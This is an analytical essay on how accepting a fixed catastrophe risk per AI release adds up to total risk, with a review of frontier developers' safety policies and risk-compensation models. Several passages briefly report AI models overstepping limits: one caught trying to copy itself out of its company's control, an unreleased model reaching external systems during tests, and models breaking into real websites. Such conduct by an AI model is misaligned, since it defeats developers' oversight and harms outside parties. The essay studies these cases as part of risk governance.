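# Total AI risk when each decision is held to a fixed risk and safety gains are spent on speed

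## How does a fixed risk per decision add up to a total?

Companies at the front of AI development release new models in a steady series, and before each release someone decides whether the danger is small enough to go ahead. Suppose a company holds to one standard throughout: a model goes out only if the chance that it leads to a catastrophe is 0.5 percent or less. Every release then passes the same test, and no decision looks worse than the one before. But each release adds a new chance of disaster to the chances the company has already taken, so the probability that disaster strikes somewhere along the way keeps climbing. The company can honour its standard every time and still end up having taken a gamble that it would have refused as a single offer. (The 0.5 percent is an invented figure that makes the arithmetic easy, and no estimate of the danger of any real model.)

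The per-decision risk, written p, is the probability of catastrophe that a decision-maker accepts in one decision, such as one model release or one year of operation. The risk tolerance is the highest p that the decision-maker will accept. Exposure is the number of units over which risk accumulates, such as releases, hours of system operation, company-months or years. Total risk is the probability of at least one catastrophe over the whole series or period. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) similarly defines total existential risk as the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe over time.

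### Adding up separate decisions

Take N releases, each with the same per-decision risk p, and assume for now that they are independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another. One release passes safely with probability 1 − p. All N pass safely with probability (1 − p)^N, and whatever is left over is the total risk:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With 20 releases at 0.5 percent risk each, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.995 to the 20th power, or about 0.905. The total risk is about 9.5 percent, 19 times what the company accepted in any one decision.

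For small values there is a shortcut, which is just to multiply: Np, here 20 times 0.5 percent, or 10 percent. The shortcut comes out slightly too high because it counts twice those cases in which two releases would both have gone wrong. At 20 releases the error hardly matters. Further along it does:

| Releases at 0.5 percent each | Total risk if independent | Shortcut Np |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
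| 10 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 50 | 22.2% | 25% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 50% |
| 200 | 63.3% | 100% |

The odds of a catastrophe pass one half at the 139th release.

Danger from a system that is already running does not arrive in countable packets, and for that case the natural unit is time. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Summed over the whole period it gives the cumulative hazard, H. To get from H to a probability, cut the period into n short intervals, each with risk H/n. The chance of surviving them all is (1 − H/n)^n, which approaches e^(−H) as the intervals shrink, so

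total risk = 1 − e^(−H)

The economist Gan (2026) calculates in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. Gan takes the monthly cap of 1 percent from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, which suggests it as an example of a limit on the existential risk that each frontier company may incur. Because the cap applies per company, exposure is measured in company-months. Two companies at the limit for a year accumulate 24 company-months, and if their hazards simply add, the total risk is about 21 percent.

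The formula can also convert a total risk back into a hazard. The same group's worked example puts the chance of an irreversible loss of human control at 75 percent over about 18 months, during which AI goes from automating software engineering to outclassing top human experts at nearly everything. Gan converts that into a cumulative hazard of 1.386, which averages 0.077 a month, nearly eight times the proposed cap. Because hazards add and probabilities do not, halving this cumulative hazard lowers the total risk from 75 percent to 50 percent, not to 37.5 percent. Halving the hazard roughly halves the total risk when that risk is small, but reduces it by a smaller proportion when it is large.

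*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) shows that the long-run chance of survival is above zero only if the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. A constant hazard fails that condition however small it is, because its sum grows without limit. A fixed standard of 0.5 percent per decision, though tolerable for a short series, is therefore fatal if the series never ends. To keep the total finite, the risk per decision has to fall fast enough. If the company in the example halved its risk with each release, from 0.5 percent to 0.25 and so on, the sum over all releases would never exceed 1 percent. If the risk fell only in proportion to the release number (half as much at the second release, a third as much at the third), the sum would still grow without limit, though extremely slowly.

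### Harm that ends the series and harm that does not

Total risk, the chance of at least one existential catastrophe in a series of releases, is the right measure because only the first catastrophe matters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define an existential catastrophe as an event that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. After one, there are no more releases to worry about, and a second could do no further harm.

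If a faulty release causes recoverable harm, such as a week of outages or a costly fraud, the company repairs the damage and releases the next model, which may cause another incident. Two such incidents are about twice as bad as one, so the useful figure is the expected number of incidents, which is exactly Np. For 200 releases at 0.5 percent each, the expected number is one, and someone insuring against outages would use that figure. The chance of at least one incident is 63 percent, which is the relevant figure for someone worried about extinction.

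The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N assumes that the releases are independent, whereas expected numbers add up whether or not they are. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026), which analyzes how strict the tests before a model's release should be, notes the same difference. Its formula for the chance that at least one candidate gets through assumes independent candidates, but its expected count of wrongly released models does not.

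### When the releases share a flaw

The risks from successive AI models are unlikely to be independent. Models from one developer tend to share data, training methods and safety tests, and a blind spot in the tests for one model is likely to be there for the next. In the extreme case, there is a 0.5 percent chance that all the models share a flaw that would be fatal in any of them, and otherwise all are safe. Each release on its own still has a 0.5 percent risk, but the total over 20 releases is also 0.5 percent, because if the first model is safe, so are the rest.

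In a milder, more realistic case, there is a 10 percent chance that all the models share a hidden flaw. Each release has a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe if the flaw exists, and no chance otherwise. The risk of any one release, judged beforehand, is again 0.5 percent. The total over 20 releases is 10 percent of 1 − 0.95^20, or 6.4 percent, about a third below the 9.5 percent for independent releases.

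*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports the same effect in measurements of AI agents that carry out security tasks in several steps. If two steps each fail 5 percent of the time and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 9.75 percent. With the correlation found in the data, it was 8.33 percent, because failures clustered on the same hard tasks. The expected number of failed steps was unchanged. With more than two steps, positive correlation between every pair can instead raise the chance of at least one failure, and the paper constructs an example in which it rises from 0.875 to 0.96. For rare catastrophes, any such increase is small. If each of 20 releases has a risk of 0.5 percent, the total risk must be between 0.5 percent and 10 percent, the sum of the individual risks, whatever the dependence between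 them. The 9.5 percent from the formula is therefore close to the worst case, and a shared flaw can make the total much lower.

Independence is a poor default assumption for the failures of AI systems with a common origin. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a preregistered test, over 18,000 tasks with fixed scoring rules, in which one AI agent hands a task to another. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90 percent of the tasks on which either failed. If the two fail equally often, adding the second instance raises the chance of at least one failure by only about a twentieth, whereas it would nearly double the chance if failures were rare and independent. Replacing the second agent with a different model significantly weakened the link between their failures, but using a different company's model made no further significant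 difference. The 90 percent figure does not carry over to a series of releases, because the test measured routine task failures by agents running side by side, and a new release is a changed model.

Dependence can also lead a developer to underestimate p. A developer often reaches a low p by stacking safeguards, each of which would have to fail. If two safeguards each fail 1 percent of the time and fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 cases. Adding a 0.1 percent chance of a common cause that knocks out both makes the joint failure rate about eleven times as high. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, says more generally that even a fairly small common cause can dominate the failure of a combined protection. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that redundancy gets too much credit exactly when the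 redundant parts share a model. Correlation also makes tests before release less informative. In one configuration in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, where a model must pass every test, raising the underlying correlation between tests from 0 to 0.5 increased the number of tests needed from 8 to 5,182. A shared flaw therefore makes the total smaller than the formula gives for a known p, but also makes it more likely that the true p is larger than the developer thinks. Which effect is larger depends on the case, and I don't expect the errors to cancel.

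### What survival proves

If releases might share a hidden flaw, each one without a catastrophe is some evidence that the flaw is absent. In the example with the 10 percent chance of a flaw, 20 such releases lower that chance to 3.8 percent and the risk of the next release from 0.5 percent to 0.19 percent, so the average risk per release is below 0.5 percent.

A fixed risk tolerance can undo this. The developer now has a model with a risk of 0.19 percent and a limit of 0.5 percent, and may use the difference for a riskier release that brings the risk back up to the limit. If it does so every time, judging each release by everything learned so far, the chance of surviving the next release is 1 − p at every stage, and the chance of surviving all of them is again (1 − p)^N. The total returns to 9.5 percent, whether or not the releases share a flaw. The reference figure therefore depends on independence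 only if p is a forecast made at the start, and not if p is the up-to-date risk at each decision.

A record without catastrophes is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), on the safety of space habitats, gives the standard bound. After E units of exposure without a catastrophe, the rate is below −ln(0.05)/E, or roughly 3/E, with 95 percent confidence. Twenty releases without a catastrophe therefore rule out only risks above about 15 percent per release, thirty times the 0.5 percent standard in the example. Confirming that standard from the record alone would take about 600 releases. The bound also holds only for independent, interchangeable units, so pooling the operating time of different designs does not provide it, and a new AI model is almost by definition a different design.

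Developers may learn more from near misses. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers could justify claiming that an AI system is safe, calls 1 − (1 − p)^n a naive model for a system made of n parts, each of which might cause a disaster on its own. If the developers catch one part trying to copy itself out of the company's control, they will probably watch all similar parts more closely. The risk is then roughly the chance that an attempt succeeds before anyone has caught one. This objection is good wherever failures give warning, but it is weaker for a flaw whose first visible sign is the catastrophe.

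### State risk and step risk

So far the unit of exposure has sometimes been a release and sometimes a month. The choice matters because risk can build up in two ways, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, gives the example of an asteroid that nobody can deflect, where the chance of a collision by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. A step risk, which some authors call a transition risk, comes from moving from one condition to another. The usual example is the creation of the first superintelligent AI, and how long that transition takes does not in general determine how dangerous it is.

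*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) illustrates state risk and step risk with a patient who has severe heart disease. The patient runs a small risk of dying each day, and this state risk accumulates until the disease is treated. Surgery would end it but carries a much larger risk of death during the operation, which is a step risk. Having the surgery sooner reduces only the accumulated state risk, by shortening the wait.

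McAleese treats superintelligence as a single step, so there is no series of risks to add up. After that step, total risk stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because a well-behaved superintelligence prevents any others. Gan's model combines a state hazard for each month that a model of a given capability is in the world with a step hazard for each unit of capability gained on the way to a stronger one. A series of releases looks more like Gan's model. But if step hazard follows the capability gained, as Gan assumes, then splitting one large advance into 20 small releases does not multiply the danger by 20, and a constant 0.5 percent per release means something different for small releases than for large ones. The formula works with any p, so whether p should be set per release is a separate judgment.

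### Is the tolerance really fixed?

All of this assumes that decision-makers stick to a fixed risk tolerance, so that when a model turns out safer than the standard requires, they may spend the difference on speed or scale. That assumption is disputed. In the model that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, a planner weighs consumption against survival. As society gets richer, further consumption is worth less and survival is worth more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety, and risk tolerance falls over time. However, this result describes what an ideal planner would do, which is weak evidence about companies in a race.

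Bostrom's figures point to a different difficulty, that the acceptable risk depends on what the gamble might win. If superintelligence would raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, then launching it lengthens the expected life of those now living at any risk of annihilation below 97 percent. If it would add only 20 years, the same calculation gives a limit of 33 percent. A decision-maker who reasoned like this would have no constant tolerance at all, and would accept more risk whenever the prize grew. (The calculation leaves future generations out, and Bostrom says so.)

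The assumption of a fixed risk fits best where a regulator sets the level. In Gan's model, a lab that reaches the monthly risk ceiling slows development just enough to stay at it and moves the freed computing power into safety research. Better safety then allows faster development, and the monthly risk stays at the ceiling as long as the ceiling binds.

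## Which measure of risk do AI developers and regulators hold down?

The formula for total risk needs a number, p, and the unit it applies to, such as one release or one year. The leading AI developers mostly specify neither. They usually judge a model, and they either write their limits as descriptions of what it can do or sum up the danger in a word such as "low". Readers have to infer any fixed risk tolerance from these rules.

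Developers publish the rules as frontier safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and says they aim to keep the risks of the most advanced models at an acceptable level. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, according to METR's figures in Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. A capability threshold names an ability, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, that would make a model too dangerous to use without stronger protection. The developer tests each new model, and if the model has the ability, the developer adds the protection or holds the model back. This decision doesn't depend on how many models are already above the threshold, so ten such models comply if each has the required safeguards.

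### What each set of rules counts

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has moved partway towards judging its models together. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model open to the public on a given date, plus any internal model whose risks from misalignment (roughly, acting against its developers' intentions) or from automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Anthropic must assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, so one judgment covers several models, and the unit assessed is the company on that date. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes the reports as quantifying risk across all its deployed models.

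The policy itself, however, sets no tolerable probability and no cap that carries over from one report to the next. It also does not specify the period in which the assessed harm might happen. If each report accepted a 0.5 percent risk for the following six months, ten consecutive reports would all comply with the policy, and the total risk over those five years would be 4.9 percent.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to bringing the absolute risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Since the rewrite of February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations include the more demanding standard, which requires a developer to make a strong argument that its systems will not contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet several of the recommendations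 but says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by capability into levels called High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Anterola and colleagues reprint both definitions from the April 2025 version. Neither definition includes a probability, a number of copies or a length of time.

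OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also takes the model as its unit. It applies to models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) published the document in May 2026 to show how its practices fit Californian and European law, and called the Preparedness Framework its continuing foundation.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. In September, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare safety cases before frontier training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably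 safe to deploy in a given context. If developers made that argument before training, they would be deciding on each training run rather than each release. An earlier check makes sense because the overhaul followed an incident in which an unreleased model got into external systems during internal tests, when a check at release would have come too late. A fixed risk per run may also allow less total risk than the same risk per release, since one run can lead to several releases, but it doesn't limit the number of runs.

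Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold when it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so this threshold is closer to a measure of risk than OpenAI's list of abilities, although it doesn't quantify "severe". Anterola and colleagues point out that because the two companies measure different things, the same ability can place a model at OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It put off defining one in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the category in version 3.0.

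The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the second draft, which Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) quote in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a developer was to state when it would stop developing or deploying a model because its safeguards could not keep the risk below an unacceptable level. Under the final Code, of July 2025, the developer still writes its own criteria for accepting a model's risks, in tiers based mainly on what the model can do. Even if every company met its criteria with every model, the criteria would give no figure for the total risk from all the models together.

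American state law uses an even smaller unit. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to mitigate catastrophic risks, which they define as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. In SB 53, the property damage has to come from a single incident, as Anterola and colleagues note. Ten incidents that each caused $300 million in damage would total $3 billion, but none would reach the $1 billion threshold.

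### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk show what a verbal limit can and cannot hold down. The company's system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is the safety document that accompanies a model) rated this risk "very low" in July 2026. Two months later, the card for Opus 5.5 rated it "low". The ratings from earlier in the year fill in the sequence:

| 2026 | What Anthropic rated | Misalignment risk |
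|---|---|---|
| February | First Risk Report | Very low |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| August | Second Risk Report | Low |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

In its April risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that the risk had gone up but kept the same rating. A verbal rating covers a range of probabilities, so the risk can rise a long way without changing the rating. If "very low" hypothetically meant anything below 0.1 percent, a model at 0.01 percent and a later one at 0.09 percent would get the same rating, even though the later model's risk was nine times as high. Verbal ratings also can't be added together to get a total for two models.

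Words like "low" are also hard to interpret, even for a single model. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had called the alignment risk "low" while the detailed section said "very low". Nothing suggests this was more than a slip, but readers would have known how large it was if the risk had been estimated numerically.

Anthropic raised its risk rating in August for more than one reason. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that recent cybersecurity incidents prompted the change. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi, who went through the 186-page report claim by claim, adds that the company's arguments supported a rating of "very low" for the main dangers it had analyzed, but that it chose "low" because it had become less certain. If so, the rating combines an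 estimate of the danger with confidence in that estimate. This is sensible caution, but it means that the change in rating between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which fall on either side of the August report, does not necessarily show that the newer model is more dangerous.

Outsiders have also questioned the lower rating. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. Automated research is a separate danger from misalignment and has its own rating. If the estimate of p is in doubt, holding it constant does little to guarantee that the actual risk stays constant.

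Axios reported that Anthropic did not broadly slow its development after the August change, but did decide not to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one. The company's risk tolerance may always have been above "low", leaving room for the increase, or it may have risen along with the risk. Outsiders could tell which if Anthropic had given a number for its tolerance in February.

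The August report does add risk up in one respect. Anthropic defines misalignment risk, in thezvi's paraphrase, as the total expected catastrophic harm, after safeguards, from all misaligned computations. More copies of a model running for longer perform more computations, so in principle wider use adds to the total. Thezvi accepts the definition as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can calculate with it, and Anthropic again gives its own result as a word rather than a number. The total also covers only the present models, including the ways they might corrupt their successors.

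Anthropic also argues that a large number of attempts helps the defenders, because a model bent on sabotage would have to consider it many times before succeeding once, and the company would probably catch it at least once. Like the similar argument in *Safety Cases*, this depends on someone monitoring the model. Thezvi objects that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs of one Anthropic evaluation, and broke into real websites in three incidents, before this was discovered in a review prompted by events at OpenAI.

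### Risk compared with what?

Many limits restrict how much risk may increase, but not its total level. Marginal risk is the danger a decision adds to those that already exist. To test it, a developer estimates the risk with all existing models in the world, estimates it again with the new model added, and goes ahead if the difference is small. When the next model is ready, the baseline includes the one just released, so the comparison starts from a higher level of risk.

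If R₀ is the yearly risk at the start and m the largest increase that the test allows, then after N releases

yearly risk ≤ R₀ + Nm

The right-hand side grows with every release, and nothing in the test stops it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the yearly risk starts at 0.5 percent and one release at the start of each year adds 0.2 percentage points. Every release passes a test with a limit of 0.2. In the tenth year the yearly risk is 2.5 percent, five times the starting level, and the total risk over the ten years is 14.9 percent. Had the yearly risk stayed at 0.5 percent, the total would have been 4.9 percent. The cumulative hazard grows in proportion to time when the level of risk is constant, but eventually grows roughly with the square of time when the level rises by a constant amount. A marginal limit is therefore much looser than a limit on the level, even when its number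 is smaller.

The risk can drift upward because the baseline moves. A developer who compared every model with the same starting world would find that the second release had brought the increase to 0.4 points, twice the limit, and would have to stop there. Some existing thresholds do use a fixed baseline. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares a model with a world without generative AI. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model can replace scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need, and gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of the comparison. Its threshold for automated AI research compares the pace of progress with the pace expected without much help from AI. Under tests like these, a series of small advances cannot escape notice just because each is small compared with the last. However, the fixed baseline helps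 decide when a model has crossed a threshold and does not limit how many models may then operate beyond it.

Other parts of Anthropic's policy use a reference point that changes each time the company publishes a new risk analysis. Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. Several minor upgrades can together amount to a significant one and trigger this requirement. Once the analysis is published, the upgraded model becomes part of the reference point.

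The policy also covers marginal risk relative to competitors. In a marginal risk analysis, as Anthropic uses the term, a company argues that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in choosing the board, must both approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must also describe how its models compare with those of competitors, what good its continued work does, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These rules don't specify how large the industry's risk may become before a small addition to it is too much.

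There is still a strong case for judging marginal risk, because a decision can only change what depends on it. Suppose that competitors' models already create a 2 percent risk and that one more model would raise it to 2.1 percent. By holding the model back, its developer would remove about a twentieth of the total risk and give up all the model's benefits, which may include safety research on advanced models. Anthropic defends its change of policy in a similar way. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An absolute limit that applied to only one company might therefore raise total risk. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

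The argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on the word "unavoidably". If two companies each release a model good enough to help terrorists carry out the same attack, taking either model away leaves the terrorists with the other. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though the two models together account for the whole danger. Each company's arithmetic is correct, but it treats the other's choice as fixed, when a joint agreement or a law could change both. A company's release may also push its competitors to release sooner, and a comparison that takes their behaviour as given leaves out that effect.

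Anthropic's policy partly answers this objection with two commitments that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors at that level of capability can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall safety. Neither commitment covers a close race against careless competitors, in which several companies add to the cumulative hazard at once. An absolute limit would be most useful in such a race, but a company acting alone can also do the least then to reduce the hazard.

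Anthropic promises to say openly when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small. GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the Risk Reports assess both overall and marginal risk, which gives the company a way to signal its view of the risk across the industry. This is useful because a regulator could act on such a signal, whereas a company that reported only marginal risks might keep reporting small numbers until a catastrophe happened.

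### What the research on thresholds recommends

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), described the alternative of stating directly how much risk is too much. They saw that this is more principled than listing dangerous abilities, but that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They therefore recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use these to set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. One of their examples limits how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. This limits only the increase in risk, and the total cannot be calculated from it without a baseline and a time period.

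Anterola and colleagues supply both for cyberattacks. They follow the earlier paper in measuring misuse by expected harm, and they count it by the year. For each type of attack,

expected yearly harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm done by a success. The additional harm from AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, summed over all types of attack. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed and each success costs $1 million, the yearly harm is $20 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, the harm comes to $45 million, of which the model has added $25 million. A further factor adjusts for how widely the developer releases the model. It is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly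 more than 1 for a model that anyone can download, copy and modify.

More attacks and wider access therefore raise the measured risk, though they would not affect whether a model crosses a capability threshold. The baseline without AI is fixed, so the harm attributed to a later model does not shrink because an earlier one has already done damage. Expected harms add up over the years, so this measure is close to what a limit on total risk would need for damage that society can recover from. It suits existential catastrophes less well.

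The paper's purpose, though, is to make companies comparable by giving them a common minimum standard that outsiders can audit. Five companies that each stayed just within the same yearly limit could together add five times as much harm as one company, if their models enabled different attacks.

The researchers make clear that their numbers are also uncertain. They estimate that cybercrime without AI would cause about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised this damage by 1 percent would add about $5 billion a year, with a range from $1 billion to $10 billion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, so a limit based on reported losses would start from a far smaller base. The researchers chose the success rates, the attack volumes and the factors for different kinds of release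 as illustrations. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any numerical limit. For automated AI research, they dropped expected harm as the measure and proposed watching for a departure from the previous pace of progress.

Raman and colleagues had reached a similar view of risk estimates a year earlier. They warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes tend to give a very broad plausible range rather than the clear threshold a regulator would like. They advise setting thresholds with a margin of safety and comparing risk with an appropriate base case to distinguish "minimal" from "substantial" increases. This advice is sound but incomplete, because if the base case is updated with each release, a long series of minimal increases can pass.

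They also widened what a threshold should cover. Their first draft, from November 2024, defined intolerable misuse risks by what a model could do. After workshops with outside experts, they added harms that build up across systems. They judged that the most likely insidious risks, such as large-scale discrimination, would come from the cumulative effect of AI in critical areas of society. No test of a single model would reveal such a harm. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's suggested cap of 1 percent per company per month at least specifies a probability, a unit and a period.

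## How much of a safety gain is spent on speed or scale?

A developer's risk limits rarely determine how it uses a safety improvement. Suppose a company is about to release a model with a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe, and a new safeguard would cut that to 0.25 percent. The company can release the same model at the lower risk, or it can release a more capable model or let more people use it until the risk is back at 0.5 percent. Economists call the second response risk compensation.

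The offset is the share of a safety gain that riskier, faster or wider use cancels. Let R₀ be the risk before the improvement, R₁ the risk if nobody then changed their behaviour, and R₂ the risk once people have adjusted:

offset = (R₂ − R₁) / (R₀ − R₁)

If the company in the example ended up at 0.3 percent, the offset would be 20 percent. A developer that always takes as much risk as a fixed tolerance allows has an offset of 100 percent by definition. The offset can exceed 100 percent, in which case the safety improvement has made a catastrophe more likely.

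### One developer making one decision

It takes only a little algebra to produce an offset that large. A single developer chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI system is or how widely it deploys the system. People outside the company have already done an amount S of safety work. The system then either causes an existential catastrophe or turns out to be safe, and the chance of survival is

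P = e^(−C/S)

The developer values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k. Here k is the value of life without the system, and C is what the system adds. The developer therefore picks the C that maximizes

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

One more unit of C adds one unit of benefit if everyone survives, but it also shrinks the chance of survival by a fraction 1/S, which puts the whole of C + k at stake. The two effects balance when (C + k)/S = 1, so the developer chooses

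C = S − k

or C = 0 if S is smaller than k. Putting this choice back into the formula for survival gives P = e^(−1 + k/S). What better safety does to survival therefore depends on k.

If k = 0, the developer thinks life without AI is no better than extinction. It sets C equal to S, so doubling safety work doubles capability, which offsets exactly 100 percent of the safety gain. The chance of survival is e^(−1), about 37 percent, however much safety work anyone does. This developer behaves as if it had a fixed risk tolerance of about 63 percent.

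Most people would put k above zero, which makes the result worse. With k = 1, survival falls from 100 percent at S = 1 to 61 percent at S = 2 and 47 percent at S = 4. At S = 1 the technology is so dangerous that the developer builds nothing, but better safety makes the gamble worth taking. When S doubles from 2 to 4, the developer wants to double C + k, also from 2 to 4, which means tripling C from 1 to 3. Capability therefore grows faster than safety, and the offset for this step is 178 percent.

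Survival rises with safety work only if k is negative, meaning the developer considers life without AI worse than extinction. With k = −1, survival rises from 14 percent at S = 1 to 22 percent at S = 2 and 29 percent at S = 4. Even then, the first doubling of safety work loses 62 percent of its effect.

The developer with k = 1 is acting in its own interest. Its expected value rises from 1.21 to 1.89 as S goes from 2 to 4, because the larger prize outweighs the larger risk. People who share the risk but not the prize are worse off.

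All this assumes that more capability always brings more benefit. At any given time, though, a developer can add only so much capability or deployment before more stops being useful or costs too much. The simplest way to include this limit is to cap C. The table uses k = 1 and a cap of 3.

| Safety work S | C without a cap | Survival | C with a cap of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
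| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 43% | 3 | 61% |
| 12 | 11 | 40% | 3 | 78% |

With the cap, survival follows a U-shaped curve. At first, safety work leads the developer to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided, so survival falls. Once C reaches the cap at S = 4, the developer can't raise it any further, so every further safety improvement reduces the risk. Flying probably went through both stages. If aircraft still crashed as often as the first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But once flying was safe enough for ordinary passengers, airlines had little to gain from flying each plane more recklessly, so further safety work made each flight much safer, though the number of flights also grew.

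The exact formula for survival matters less than how safety work enters it. If doubling S lets the developer double C at the same risk, a developer with k = 0 responds to safety gains by increasing capability and leaving the risk unchanged. With P = 1 − C²/S, survival stays at 67 percent instead of 37 percent, but it still doesn't depend on S. The offset is smaller for safety work that helps mainly at modest levels of capability. If a safeguard protects a model the company was going to release anyway but would fail on a far more powerful model it is holding back, the safeguard gives the company little reason to release the more powerful one.

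Misjudging the risk doesn't remove the effect either. If the developer believes it has twice as much safety as it does, it sets C = 2S − k. With k = 0, survival falls to 14 percent and again stays there whatever S is. But a developer that notices only part of a safety improvement spends only part of it.

The model covers only one decision, so its 63 percent risk is per decision. Two such decisions would leave a 14 percent chance of survival, and ten would leave about one chance in 22,000. A real developer that expected to make nine more decisions would be more careful with the first, since a catastrophe would also eliminate the benefits of the other nine. Like a larger k, those later benefits make the developer more cautious at a given level of safety, but they also let it give up more caution as safety improves.

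### What drivers did with safer cars

Economists have argued about the size of the offset since the 1970s, mostly by studying cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual brakes and padded instrument panels among the features the American government required carmakers to fit in the mid to late 1960s. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the offsets were "virtually complete" and that regulation had not reduced deaths. His data over time suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but had led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents.

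Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and compared it with the actual rate. He recalls in an interview with Chris Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that his research assistant could not find any benefit. He explained the result by treating "driving intensity", meaning speed and thrills, as something people trade safety for.

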